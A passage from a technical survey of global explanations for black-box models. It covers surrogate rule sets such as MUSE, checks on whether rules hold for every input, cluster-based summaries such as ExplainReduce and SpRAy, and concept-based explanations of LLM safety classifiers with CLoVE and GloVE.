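- *cover*: the number of records to which at least one rule applies.
- *disagreement*: the number of records that a rule labels differently from the black box, added up over the rules.
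- *overlap*: the number of records that meet both rules of a pair, added up over all pairs.
- *conditions*: the total number of conditions, with the outer ones counted again for each inner rule.
- *shared*: the number of times a feature appears in both an outer condition and an inner rule. Penalising this keeps the description of a region separate from the description of behaviour within it.

Rule sets also had strict limits in the MUSE experiments, with at most 20 rules and five regions per set and at most seven conditions in any outer or inner part.

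The disagreement term counts mistakes made by individual rules, excluding the default rule, so it is not quite one minus fidelity. In the bank example it equals 2, for applicants 3 and 5. The finished surrogate also disagrees with the black box twice, but on applicants 3 and 9. The objective penalises rule B for applicant 5 even though the tie-break corrects the error, and it ignores the default rule's mistake on applicant 9. This is reasonable if people will read the rules one at a time, because rule B is misleading about applicant 5 even with the tie-break.

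### Searching for the best set

The value of a rule depends on which other rules are in the set. Suppose rule X covers applicants 1 to 5, rule Y covers 6 to 10 and rule Z covers 3 to 8, and the summary may contain only two rules. Z covers the most applicants, but adding X or Y to it brings the total only to eight, while X and Y together cover all ten. Even if coverage is the only goal, choosing the best set of a given size is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. Trying every combination is infeasible, since there are about 4 × 10⁶⁷ ways to choose 20 rules from 20,000.

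BETA and MUSE use local search instead. They start with the single best rule, then add, remove or swap rules as long as each change improves the objective by more than a tiny factor. They run this search four times, each time excluding the rules chosen in earlier rounds, and keep the best result.

The objective is *submodular*, meaning that a new rule adds less to a large set than to a small one. For such objectives, a theorem guarantees that local search with *k* constraints of a suitable kind reaches at least

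$$\frac{1}{k + 2 + 1/k + \delta}$$

of the best possible value, where δ is a small positive number. With three constraints, that is about a fifth.

This guarantee is very weak. The theorem requires an objective that is never negative, so Lakkaraju and colleagues add a large constant to each penalty term. The constants don't change which set is best, but they raise every set's score, so even a poor set can reach a fifth of the best value. With 33,000 records and 100 combinations for each level, the constant for disagreement is 330 million and the one for overlap is 3.3 trillion, while coverage can add at most 33,000. If the weights are equal, an empty set of rules scores more than 99.99% of the maximum, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

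The theorem also requires that, given two permitted sets of different sizes, the smaller can always be extended with some rule from the larger. The limit on regions does not guarantee this. With a limit of five regions, for example, a set of five rules in five regions cannot take any rule from a set of six rules that all lie in a sixth region. The case for MUSE therefore rests on its experimental results.

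Running time is a further difficulty. *Interpretable Decision Sets* has a stronger guarantee, two fifths of the best value, and reports learning from hundreds of thousands of records within minutes. But *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) found the published code impractically slow with more than 1,000 candidate rules, and ran it only on datasets with fewer than 900.

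Other methods choose rules using different objectives. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) treats low overlap between rules as a form of diversity, and its greedy method guarantees at least half the best objective value. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) looks for the smallest possible set, measured by the number of rules or the total number of conditions. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for coverage and reports average coverage more than 2.5 times that of the next best algorithm. Its rules predict true labels, but the same algorithms could build a surrogate.

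### Fidelity and the number of rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE on records of about 86,000 defendants in bail hearings, 21,000 high-school students and 33,000 people with or without a diagnosis of depression. They give detailed results for a five-layer neural network trained on the depression data, and report similar findings elsewhere. They compared MUSE with the 2016 decision sets and Bayesian decision lists, both refitted to the network's outputs, and with a variant of LIME that fits a small decision set around each of several chosen cases.

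MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to do as well. Lakkaraju and colleagues reported about 85% for BETA at 10 conditions, on the same data and the same kind of network. BETA also reached 85% with five regions, while LIME needed about 20. When measured by the number of rules, however, MUSE and the 2016 decision sets both did better than the other methods, so the main benefit of the two-level structure seems to be shorter rules rather than fewer rules.

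The rules are still long. Twenty rules of 10 conditions each add up to 200 conditions, although the reader sees each outer condition only once per region. A reader who read them all would have a description that is wrong about one person in five.

The sets covered 95% to 98% of the records, and overlap was 1% to 2%. These figures partly reflect the tuning. Lakkaraju and colleagues lowered the weights one at a time and stopped when coverage on a validation sample fell below 95%, more than 5% of records met several rules, or fidelity fell to 85% or lower. They tuned the 2016 method the same way, and its coverage and overlap were similar.

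*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) gives a better idea of how many rules a summary needs. Its method fits a random forest to the black box's outputs and treats the path to each node as a candidate rule. The user sets a minimum fidelity and coverage for each rule and a maximum length. The program then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most records not yet covered. On nine of ten datasets, about 30 rules were enough for reasonable coverage. The tenth, which had seven classes of obesity, needed more. Every rule has to meet the minimum fidelity, which Yuan and colleagues varied from 70% to 90%, so the reader knows how reliable each rule is on the data used to build it. MUSE's objective doesn't guarantee a minimum fidelity for each rule.

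In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), the black box is a neural network that classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On the citation dataset Cora, the paper's method reached a fidelity of 90.7% with 77 rules, while a rival method reached 78.6% with 318. On PubMed, another citation dataset, the paper's method reached 99.9% with 31 rules. The number of rules evidently depends heavily on the model and the data, and even 77 is more than most people would read. One can also build a set of rules from explanations of single predictions, as *CFIRE* (2025) does.

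### Letting the user choose the regions

A doctor may want to know what the model predicts for smokers who don't exercise, but a general summary might mention neither smoking nor exercise. The doctor can enter these two features into MUSE, which then builds its outer conditions only from them. The penalty on shared features makes MUSE less likely to use them again in the inner rules.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE's customised summaries by drawing the chosen features at random 100 times. For comparison, they divided the data by every combination of values of those features and fitted an ordinary decision set to each part. At the same fidelity, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules and its rules were 17.5% shorter, presumably because it can combine groups that the model treats alike. In a separate test, people answered questions about the model faster with a customised summary. But whoever chooses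 the features influences what readers notice, and in a later study of bail decisions, researchers used MUSE to build misleading summaries.

### Whether a rule holds for every input

Most people would read "if debt exceeds 40% and the job is less than a year old, the model predicts high risk" as a statement about all such applicants. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, distinguish two versions of that statement. A rule *R* with outcome *y* is *data consistent* if

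$$f(x) = y \;\text{ for every record } x \in D \text{ that meets } R$$

and *globally consistent* if the same holds for every possible input, not just those in the dataset *D*. Suppose the bank's records contain four customers with ten open accounts, and the model rejects all four. The rule "customers with ten open accounts are rejected" is then data consistent, but the model might accept a fifth customer with ten accounts and a high income.

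The terms vary between papers. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) calls a rule "globally consistent" if no past case contradicts it. In its example, 700 earlier cases satisfy a credit rule, and the model labels all of them high risk. If those cases were a random sample and someone had written the rule before seeing them, they would show with 95% confidence that the rule fails for fewer than 0.43% of similar applicants. But the program selected the rule because it had no exceptions in the data, so the evidence is weaker. The evidence also does not cover applicants unlike those in the records.

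MUSE's rules don't meet even the weaker standard. If a rule set covers at least 95% of the records and has a fidelity of 80%, it disagrees with the black box on 20% of the records, and the default rule can account for at most 5 percentage points of that. At least 15% of the records must therefore meet a rule whose label differs from the black box's. A MUSE rule is best read as describing what the black box usually does, and a reader would need each rule's agreement rate to know how often it holds.

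Most of the evidence on global consistency comes from methods that explain one prediction with a rule. These rules are general in form, so the same test applies. Anchors, the best known method, looks for a few facts about a case that keep the prediction the same with high probability when everything else changes. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked Anchors rules against XGBoost models with 50 trees per class. They translated each model into logical formulas and used a solver to search for an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different prediction. Their program replaced rules that failed with ones that hold everywhere, and shortened rules that were longer than necessary.

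| Dataset | Cases | Anchors rules that fail | Mean conditions, Anchors | Mean conditions, corrected rules | Mean checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.17 s |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.05 s |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.11 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending scores) | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.06 s |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 1.33 s |

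On four of the five datasets, most of the Anchors rules fail because they are too short. For the German credit model, a rule that holds everywhere needs conditions on an average of nine of the 21 features, while the Anchors rules have about two. They are easier to read partly because they leave out necessary conditions.

Some exceptions are easy to find. To explain why a toy animal classifier labelled a pit viper a reptile, Anchors produced the rule that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. The same dataset contains a toad that meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The corrected rule has six conditions, including having a tail and no legs.

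Geng and colleagues obtained similar results with 10,000 people from the census data and a decision tree classifier. About 87.0% of Anchors rules failed, as did 97.4% of the rules from MinSetCover, a method that checks only the records in the database. They also ran both methods on classifiers that each consisted of a single known rule. When that rule had six conditions, only 7.8% of Anchors rules and 1.3% of MinSetCover rules were globally consistent.

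### The cost of checking

Checking a rule by brute force means trying every combination of values for the features that the rule leaves free. In a 34-feature dataset from the review site Yelp, a rule that fixes 10 features leaves 24 free. Checking it would take about 17 million queries if each free feature had two possible values, and 10²⁴ if each had ten.

The solver used by Ignatiev and colleagues avoids this and proves its answer, but it needs access to the model's internals. Geng and colleagues' method only needs to query the model. It holds the features in the rule fixed and runs a program called GeCo, which searches for an input with the opposite outcome. Any such input disproves the rule and also helps to repair it, because a globally consistent rule must contain at least one condition that the input violates.

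However, a rule may still be false even if GeCo finds nothing. On the Yelp data, where the classifier was a neural network, between 16% and 23% of the rules that Geng and colleagues built this way were inconsistent. A single GeCo search took about 2 seconds on this network, compared with 0.09 seconds on a simpler credit model.

Proofs take far longer for image classifiers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares Anchors with a method that finds a group of pixels and proves that they fix the prediction, as long as the other pixels change only within a given range. Even under that restriction, Anchors explanations held for only 25% of handwritten digits, 3% of small photographs and 17% of traffic signs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the proven explanations took about 2 minutes for a digit, 20 minutes for a photograph and nearly 3 hours for a traffic sign.

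### Exceptions that could never occur

The strict test may also be unfair, since a solver can refute a rule with an applicant who could not exist. Marques-Silva acknowledges this objection to the results for boosted trees. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) addresses it by inferring constraints from the data and ignoring inputs that violate them. For several models, fewer than 20% of Anchors explanations were correct when every input counted. With the constraints, the figure was mostly above 60%. A large share of the failures therefore came from unrealistic inputs, but many rules still failed on inputs the constraints allowed. The constraints are inferred from a finite dataset, so they may also exclude unusual people who do exist.

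For a regulator who can only query the model, it is more practical to estimate how often each rule fails by sampling, as ReasonX does for its answers, but with realistic applicants who meet the rule's conditions. If 3,000 independent draws produce no exception, the failure rate among such applicants is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) applies a related idea to choosing features. It scores a set of features by how consistently the model behaves among inputs that share the same values for them. Income might settle the decision for one applicant but score low overall if, for most people, the model combines income with other facts. The score also depends on the sample, and can miss interactions that appear only in combinations of values the sample leaves out.

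## Summarising a model by clusters

Sorting similar inputs into clusters can help to summarise a black box that treats different kinds of input differently, because a single description of all inputs may average the differences away. Suppose an extra year in the same job raises the score from a bank's model by 2 points for 600 applicants and lowers it by 3 points for another 400. The average effect is

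$$\frac{600 \times 2 - 400 \times 3}{1000} = 0$$

so anyone who sees only the average will think that the model ignores time in the job, although it affects every applicant. With one cluster for the 600 and another for the 400, a summary can report both effects.

An analyst can use clustering in three ways: to group the inputs and fit a simple model to each group, to group explanations of single predictions so that a few represent hundreds, or to describe each existing group with a rule. The same techniques work on other items, such as concepts in texts or a neural network's internal vectors.

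### Turning clusters into a surrogate

To serve as a surrogate, a clustering needs an *assignment rule* that places new inputs in clusters and an *output rule* for each cluster, such as a class, a constant or a formula. Without both rules, it makes no predictions, so no one can compute its fidelity. For example, knowing that 600 applicants belong to the same cluster isn't enough to know what score the model gives them.

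Assigning applicants to the wrong cluster can greatly reduce R². Suppose that time in the job has the same average and spread in both groups, and that nothing else affects the score. The best single straight line for all 1,000 applicants is then flat, with an R² of 0. Two clusters with slopes of +2 and −3 reach an R² of 1 if every applicant is in the right cluster, but the slope is off by 5 for anyone in the wrong one. If time in the job has a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 0.6 × 2² + 0.4 × 3² = 6. Misplacing a random 10% of applicants produces an average squared error of 0.1 × 5² = 2.5, which lowers R² to 1 − 2.5/6 ≈ 0.58. Misplacing 24% lowers it to 0, the same as for the single line.

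A builder can avoid these errors during fitting by giving each applicant whichever formula best matches the black box. But this requires the black box's output, which the surrogate is supposed to predict. A model-based tree doesn't need that output, because its splits determine which formula applies to a new applicant.

### Choices behind a clustering

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns each input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the inputs assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst has to choose *k* and how to measure distance.

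The choice of distance measure can change which applicants are grouped together. Suppose applicant A earns 30,000 and has a debt of 20% of income, B earns 30,500 and has a debt of 70%, and C earns 34,000 and has a debt of 20%. In raw units, A is about 500 from B and 4,000 from C, so A and B look alike. If the analyst divides income by a typical spread of 10,000 and debt by one of 20 percentage points, A is 2.5 from B and 0.4 from C. Neither measure takes account of what the bank's model does. *Interpretable Clustering* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar lending example, in which a conventional algorithm treats age, gender, income and credit score as equally important. The algorithm may produce well-separated groups of applicants, but the black box might treat two of those groups identically and divide a third in half.

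The number of clusters is also hard to choose. Adding clusters nearly always improves agreement with the model on the inputs used for fitting. With one cluster per input, agreement is perfect but the summary is useless. Agreement on new inputs is a better guide because it usually stops improving at some point.

Even a good clustering can be hard to describe. If half the members of a cluster have no savings and the other half have 100,000, its centre has savings of 50,000, which no member has. For a yes-or-no feature such as self-employment, the centre may have a value of 40%, which no individual can have. An analyst can instead present a real member near the centre, but that person may still be unlike most of the group.

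### Choosing a few explanations from many

An alternative is to group inputs by how the black box behaves on them. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observe in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that explanations of similar inputs are often almost interchangeable. If so, a few explanations may be able to replace hundreds.

ExplainReduce, the method of Seppäläinen and colleagues, starts with a large set of local models, typically 500. Each is a small formula that LIME or another local method has fitted around one input. The program runs every formula on every input and records the errors in a table, where $L_{ij}$ is the disagreement between formula *i* and the black box on input *j*. It then selects *k* formulas, called proxies, and assigns each input to the proxy with the smallest error. Inputs that share a proxy form a cluster, so the method doesn't need a measure of distance between inputs to form clusters.

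The invented table below has three formulas and six applicants.

| Formula | Applicant 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.257 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.120 |

Which two formulas to keep depends on the objective. ExplainReduce offers three:

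- *Maximum coverage* counts the inputs for which at least one proxy has an error within a tolerance ε. This is stricter than the coverage of a rule set, since a rule covers an input even if its prediction is wrong.
- *Minimum loss* takes the smallest error that any proxy achieves on each input, and minimises the average of these.
- The *balanced* objective combines the two:

$$U(S) = \lambda\, C(S) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} - \mathcal{L}(S)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}}$$

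Here *S* is the set of proxies, *C* is its coverage, $\mathcal{L}$ is its average error and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the error of a baseline. The default λ of 0.5 weights the two parts equally.

For all three, the program uses a greedy algorithm. It starts with no proxies and repeatedly adds the formula that improves the objective most, until it has *k*. For maximum coverage with a tolerance of 0.10, it picks A, which covers four applicants, and then B, which covers the other two. For minimum loss, it picks C first because C has the lowest average error, and then A, for a combined error of 0.08. A and B together would have had an error of 0.07, but the algorithm does not remove C after adding it.

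A theorem limits how much such mistakes can cost. The greedy set reaches at least

$$1 - \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the best possible value. That is 75% for two proxies and 67% for five, and it never falls below 63%. The guarantee is more useful than the one for MUSE because no large constant inflates the score. For minimum loss, though, it applies to the improvement over the baseline. If the baseline error is 1.0 and the best set has an error of 0.1, the general 63% bound allows the greedy set an error of 0.43. In practice the results were closer to the optimum. Seppäläinen and colleagues could compute the best set of five when there were only 100 LIME formulas to choose from. On four datasets, greedy coverage averaged 97% to 99% of the maximum, while greedy error on the fitting data averaged 1.25 to 2.08 times the minimum.

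They tested the method on twelve datasets, six with numerical outputs and six with classes. They call the average error "fidelity", so a lower fidelity is better in their charts. The error on new inputs fell quickly as they added proxies and changed little beyond five. On most of the datasets, five proxies did about as well as the full set of 500 local models, and sometimes better, probably because selection favours formulas that work for many inputs. Proxies chosen at random did worse.

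Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on synthetic data with four groups of inputs, each with its own linear formula. It recovered four proxies with coefficients close to the true ones. They also used it on a random forest that sorts jets, the sprays of particles from proton collisions, by whether a quark or a gluon produced them. Four proxies agreed with the physics, for example in linking wide jets to gluons.

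The coverage figures need more caution, because they are calculated by choosing the best proxy for each input once the black box's output is known. Five "formulas" that returned 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for every applicant would have 100% coverage at a tolerance of 0.1, since any probability is within 0.1 of one of them. The error on new inputs is a fairer test. For each new input, ExplainReduce uses the proxy of the most similar input in the fitting data, so the choice of distance measure matters again.

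This assignment step may explain why, on the census income data, a single linear formula for everyone had a lower error on new inputs than even the full set of local models, although it was within the tolerance for only about 60% of people. The proxies did better on the fitting data. Anyone who builds a clustered surrogate should therefore compare it with a single formula on new inputs before accepting the extra complexity.

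### Describing clusters with rules

Someone given five formulas by ExplainReduce still doesn't know which applicants each one applies to. The assignment rule consists of a few hundred or more stored inputs and a distance calculation, which nobody can read. A short description of each cluster would help, and Hu and colleagues survey the usual forms, which include decision trees, rules, representative members and regions with flat boundaries.

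Cluster-Explorer generates rules for groups that another program has already formed. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek, 2024) scores each rule on three measures. For example, a rule with three conditions might match 370 of the 373 people in a cluster, along with 20 people from other clusters.

- *Coverage* is the share of the cluster that meets the rule, 370/373 or 99%.
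- *Separation error* is the share of people meeting the rule who belong elsewhere, 20/390 or 5%.
- *Conciseness* is one divided by the number of conditions, or 0.33.

The program divides numerical features into ranges in several ways and searches for combinations of conditions that most of the cluster satisfies. It discards a rule if another does at least as well on all three measures and better on one. In the example, the program also keeps a two-condition rule (aged 16 to 35, with schooling between levels 4 and 13), which has a coverage of 95% and a separation error of 4%. It is shorter but covers somewhat less of the cluster.

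Ofek tested Cluster-Explorer on 98 clusterings. These came from applying 16 combinations of data preparation and clustering algorithm to 19 datasets, then dropping the clusterings with poorly separated groups. The quality score was the average of coverage, conciseness and one minus the separation error. Cluster-Explorer averaged 0.84, compared with 0.72 for SkopeRules, which takes rules from a random forest, and 0.58 for a decision tree. It did best on k-means clusters, which tend to be round and compact, and worst on the irregular clusters produced by the affinity propagation algorithm.

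The score gives brevity a lot of weight. The three-condition rule above gets 0.76, while a one-condition rule with the worst values that the experiments allowed, 80% coverage of the cluster and a separation error of 30%, would get 0.83. In a small study, 12 people with a background in data analysis rated Cluster-Explorer's rules 5.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.7 for SkopeRules and 1.7 for descriptions that presented the member nearest to the cluster's centre.

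These results do not measure fidelity to a predictor, because Cluster-Explorer explains a grouping and none of the 98 groupings involved a black box of the kind a bank uses. An analyst could still apply it to the clusters from ExplainReduce to give a readable description of whom each formula applies to. The separation error would then matter more than the analyst might assume from the average score, because a person who fits the description of the wrong cluster would get the wrong formula.

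### Grouping heatmaps to find shortcuts

Clusters of explanations can be useful without becoming a surrogate at all. An image classifier may label a thousand photographs "horse" for several different reasons, and nobody has time to inspect a thousand explanations. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced a method called SpRAy for this problem. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching its trainer's reactions.)

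SpRAy first computes a heatmap for each image, which shows how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output. It does this by tracing the output back through the model's layers, so it needs access to the model's internals. It then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, clusters them, and looks for a number of clusters at which the groups are clearly separate. A person examines typical members of each group. Clustering the heatmaps rather than the photographs is essential because two pictures of horses in a field may look alike and receive the same label, even if different parts of the pictures produced that label.

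One classifier in the study was trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and its heatmaps for horses formed four clusters. In one cluster the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another the hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, both highlighted a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. The distance measure probably split this one strategy into two because the tag lands in a different place in upright and wide photographs once their heatmaps are made the same shape.

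Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the finding on the classifier. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from car to horse. A neural network trained on the same photographs did not have this weakness for horses, but SpRAy revealed that it recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding a program had added to make the images square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this reliance on padding when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

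SpRAy has no output rule or fidelity score. It suggests what a model may be relying on, and the experiments with the tag and the padding provided the evidence. A surrogate that matched only the model's labels could have missed both faults, since those labels were mostly right.

### Merging local rules

If the local explanations are rules, a program can merge similar ones into more general rules. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts with one rule for each record in a dataset. Each rule comes from the method in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), which generates artificial cases around the record and fits a small tree to the black box's outputs for them. Like LIME, this method relies on the boundary between classes being simpler near the record.

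GLocalX measures how similar two sets of rules are by dividing the number of records that both cover by the number that at least one covers. It repeatedly merges the most similar pair, provided the result is at least as good on a score that balances fidelity against rule length. At the end, it removes the rules with the lowest fidelity.

*Join* combines rules with the same prediction. It widens the conditions on features found in both rules and drops conditions found in only one. Suppose the bank's local rules are "if debt exceeds 50% and the job is less than a year old, predict high risk" and "if debt exceeds 40% and the applicant missed a payment, predict high risk". Their join is "if debt exceeds 40%, predict high risk". It covers an applicant with a debt of 45%, ten years in the job and a perfect payment record, whom neither local rule covers.

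When two rules have different predictions, *cut* leaves the one with higher fidelity unchanged and narrows the other to reduce the overlap. Because it works on one feature at a time, it can remove too much. In an example by Setzu and colleagues, one rule denies loans of at least 10,000 to unemployed people aged 25 or over, and the other accepts managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. No applicant can satisfy both rules, but the cut still restricts the second to managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for between 8,000 and 10,000.

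The merged rules nevertheless describe the black box better than the original rules. The table shows fidelities for random forests on new records. The last column is for a surrogate tree with at most four levels, grown directly on the forest's outputs.

| Dataset | All local rules pooled | Merged rules (number) | Surrogate tree (number of rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.876 | 0.902 (10) | 0.935 (26) |
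| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.658 | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) |
| Italian tax records | 0.794 | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) |
| German credit | 0.766 | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) |

On the COMPAS data, pooling all 1,515 local rules gives a fidelity of 0.658, while six merged rules reach 0.870. A rule that works near the record it came from may also cover distant records where it is wrong, and pooling does not correct this. However, the small surrogate tree, which skips the local stage, has higher fidelity than the merged rules on three of the four datasets, though GLocalX gives a shorter summary.

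Three of the six COMPAS rules only add conditions to another rule with the same prediction, so they can affect the result only by breaking ties. One of the other three, as printed, predicts that men under 45 with at least four earlier offences will not reoffend. The forest was right about only 55% of defendants, so the rule may correctly describe a poor model, or the paper may have swapped the labels.

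*CFIRE* avoids the join's unsupported generalisation. It finds combinations of features that the local explanations often mark as important together, then draws the smallest box around each group of inputs with the same predicted class, so no rule extends beyond the range of the inputs in its box. An unusual applicant may therefore fall outside every box and get no prediction. In tests on 700 black boxes, 50 for each of 14 datasets, the choice of local explanation method strongly affected the quality of the final rules, so errors in the local explanations can carry over into the summary.

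### Guarantees that do not survive aggregation

Some local explanations come with a proof, but the proof does not carry over to a summary built from them. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* shows why. Its black box might sort scientific papers by subject, using the words in each paper and in papers up to two citation links away. Each word adds a fixed amount to each subject's score, so one can compute the worst case exactly.

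Suppose five words contribute +5, +2, +1, −2 and −1 to the lead of "databases" over the only alternative. If the first word stays, the lead is smallest when the other two positive words are removed and the two negative ones remain. The lead is then 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, so the first word guarantees the prediction whichever other words are removed. The guarantee doesn't cover adding new words. For every paper, the method finds a minimal set of words with this property.

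To combine these sets into global rules, the method has to discard which neighbouring paper contained each word and how much the word contributed. It records only that a word a given number of links away belongs to a paper's explanation. The same word might contribute only +2 to another paper, because it arrives through a neighbour with many links. Against the same harmful words, the lead would be 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the word would guarantee that paper's prediction only together with other words. A rule containing this word alone would treat the two papers alike.

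The method then fits a decision tree of up to 12 levels to these records and reads the rules from its branches. The paper states that the global rules "carry no explicit sufficiency certificate". In Citeseer, a citation dataset, every paper has an explanation with a guarantee, but the 72 global rules assign about one paper in six a different subject than the black box does.

These rules also can't replace the black box for someone who has only the paper. Applying a rule to a new paper requires knowing which words belong to that paper's explanation, and finding them requires the black box's weights and its predicted subject. The reported fidelity may be too high, since an explanation for "databases" consists of words that favour databases, so the tree's inputs partly reveal the answer. A tree that used the words in the papers directly would be a fairer test of how well short rules can describe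 the classifier.

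## Summaries built with language models

The rules and clusters described so far mostly refer to named columns, such as debt or years in the job, which text doesn't have. A company that runs a chatbot might use a second model to screen prompts for harm, including prompts such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" To write rules of the form "if the prompt contains X, the model labels it harmful", people first need a list of things that X could be.

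Language models can propose such a list. They can also write an entire surrogate, including for models that do have ordinary columns.

### Words as columns

The simplest solution is to give each word its own column. *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) does this with GELPE, which runs a local method such as LIME on many texts, averages each word's influence and keeps the most influential words for each class, usually 50 to 250. It also adds columns for pairs of these words that appear close together. Each text becomes a row of ones and zeros, and CART fits a tree to the black box's outputs. GELPE then turns the tree's leaves into an ordered list of rules.

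Agiollo and colleagues tested GELPE on classifiers built from BERT, an early language model. For a classifier of spam comments on YouTube, GELPE produced 32 rules with 88% fidelity using 50 words per class, and 57 rules with 94% fidelity using 150. One sign of spam in the rules was the misspelling "suscribe". For a classifier that detects moral values such as loyalty in tweets about Hurricane Sandy, no version exceeded 63% fidelity.

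The length of the list depended heavily on the local method used to choose the words. On tweets about the 2016 US election, one method led to 430 rules with about 20 conditions each, while another led to 16 rules with about four conditions each, at nearly the same fidelity (69% and 68%).

Rules about words work when a few words are enough to identify the class, as they often are with spam. They are less suited to judging harm, because a question can be harmless even if it contains the word "weapon", or harmful without containing any alarming words.

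### Finding concepts with CLoVE

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues at IBM (2025) set out to explain language models that judge text. They used concepts, such as "culinary context", instead of words. Their two black boxes were IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard, which both label text as harmful or harmless.

The first part of their method, CLoVE, explains one verdict at a time. In their example, a classifier wrongly labels the prompt "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE then takes three steps:

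1. A separate language model argues for each possible verdict and condenses its arguments into short concepts.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the classifier towards each verdict. Here they are "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. A language model checks whether these words support each concept, and CLoVE discards the concepts that they don't support.

The resulting explanation is that the prompt is harmful *because* of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context and genuine inquiry. The "despite" clause is useful to whoever maintains the classifier, since it suggests an exception the classifier should have made.

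Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE verifies that its concepts are enough to change the classifier's decision, but none of the three steps tests this. LIME removes words and reruns the classifier, which gives some evidence that the words matter, but the link from those words to the concept rests only on a language model's output. "Cut off" would support "distressing imagery" equally well if the classifier reacted to that phrase in any context, including a question about cutting off a phone contract.

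The concepts also come from a model other than the one being explained. That model is likely to propose sensible reasons for calling a prompt harmful, so if the classifier reacts to something odd, such as unusual punctuation, the list of candidates will probably not include it.

### Merging concepts with GloVE

The second part, GloVE, combines many of these explanations into one set of rules. Suppose CLoVE has explained three verdicts:

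- Harmful because of a bomb recipe, despite a video game setting.
- Harmful because of building a gun, despite a fictional story.
- Harmless because of novel writing, despite knife making.

GloVE stores the concepts as points in a graph, with arguments for "harmful" on one side and arguments for "harmless" on the other. An arrow runs from each "because" concept to the "despite" concepts in the same explanation. GloVE then repeats the following steps:

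1. It finds a cluster of concepts with similar meanings on one side of the graph, such as "bomb recipe", "building a gun" and "knife making".
2. A language model proposes several labels for the cluster, perhaps "weapon making" and "explosives".
3. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each label follows from each concept. GloVE picks the label that follows from the most concepts with a probability above a threshold. "Weapon making" follows from all three, while "explosives" follows only from the bomb recipe.
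4. The label replaces the concepts that passed the check, and takes over their arrows.

The check stops the language model from producing a label that has little to do with the cluster, but not one that is too broad. "Dangerous activity" also follows from all three concepts, so it would score as well as "weapon making" even though it is less informative.

At the end, GloVE turns each remaining concept into a rule. If the other side of the graph has merged into "fictional context", the example produces two rules:

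- Harmful if weapon making, despite fictional context.
- Harmless if fictional context, despite weapon making.

A rule with a "despite" clause applies only if the text contains the first concept and at least one concept from the clause. Both rules therefore apply to any request about weapons in fiction, and they give opposite verdicts. Neither applies to a request for a weapon with no fictional context, so another rule would have to cover it, although someone who reads "harmful despite fictional context" would naturally assume that the plain request is harmful too.

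Gajcin and colleagues prove two properties of the merged graph. The first is that merging preserves the arrows, so concepts that appeared together in an explanation remain connected through their labels. The second is a lower bound on the probability of each final label:

$$P(\text{label}) > t^{N} \sum_z P(c_z)$$

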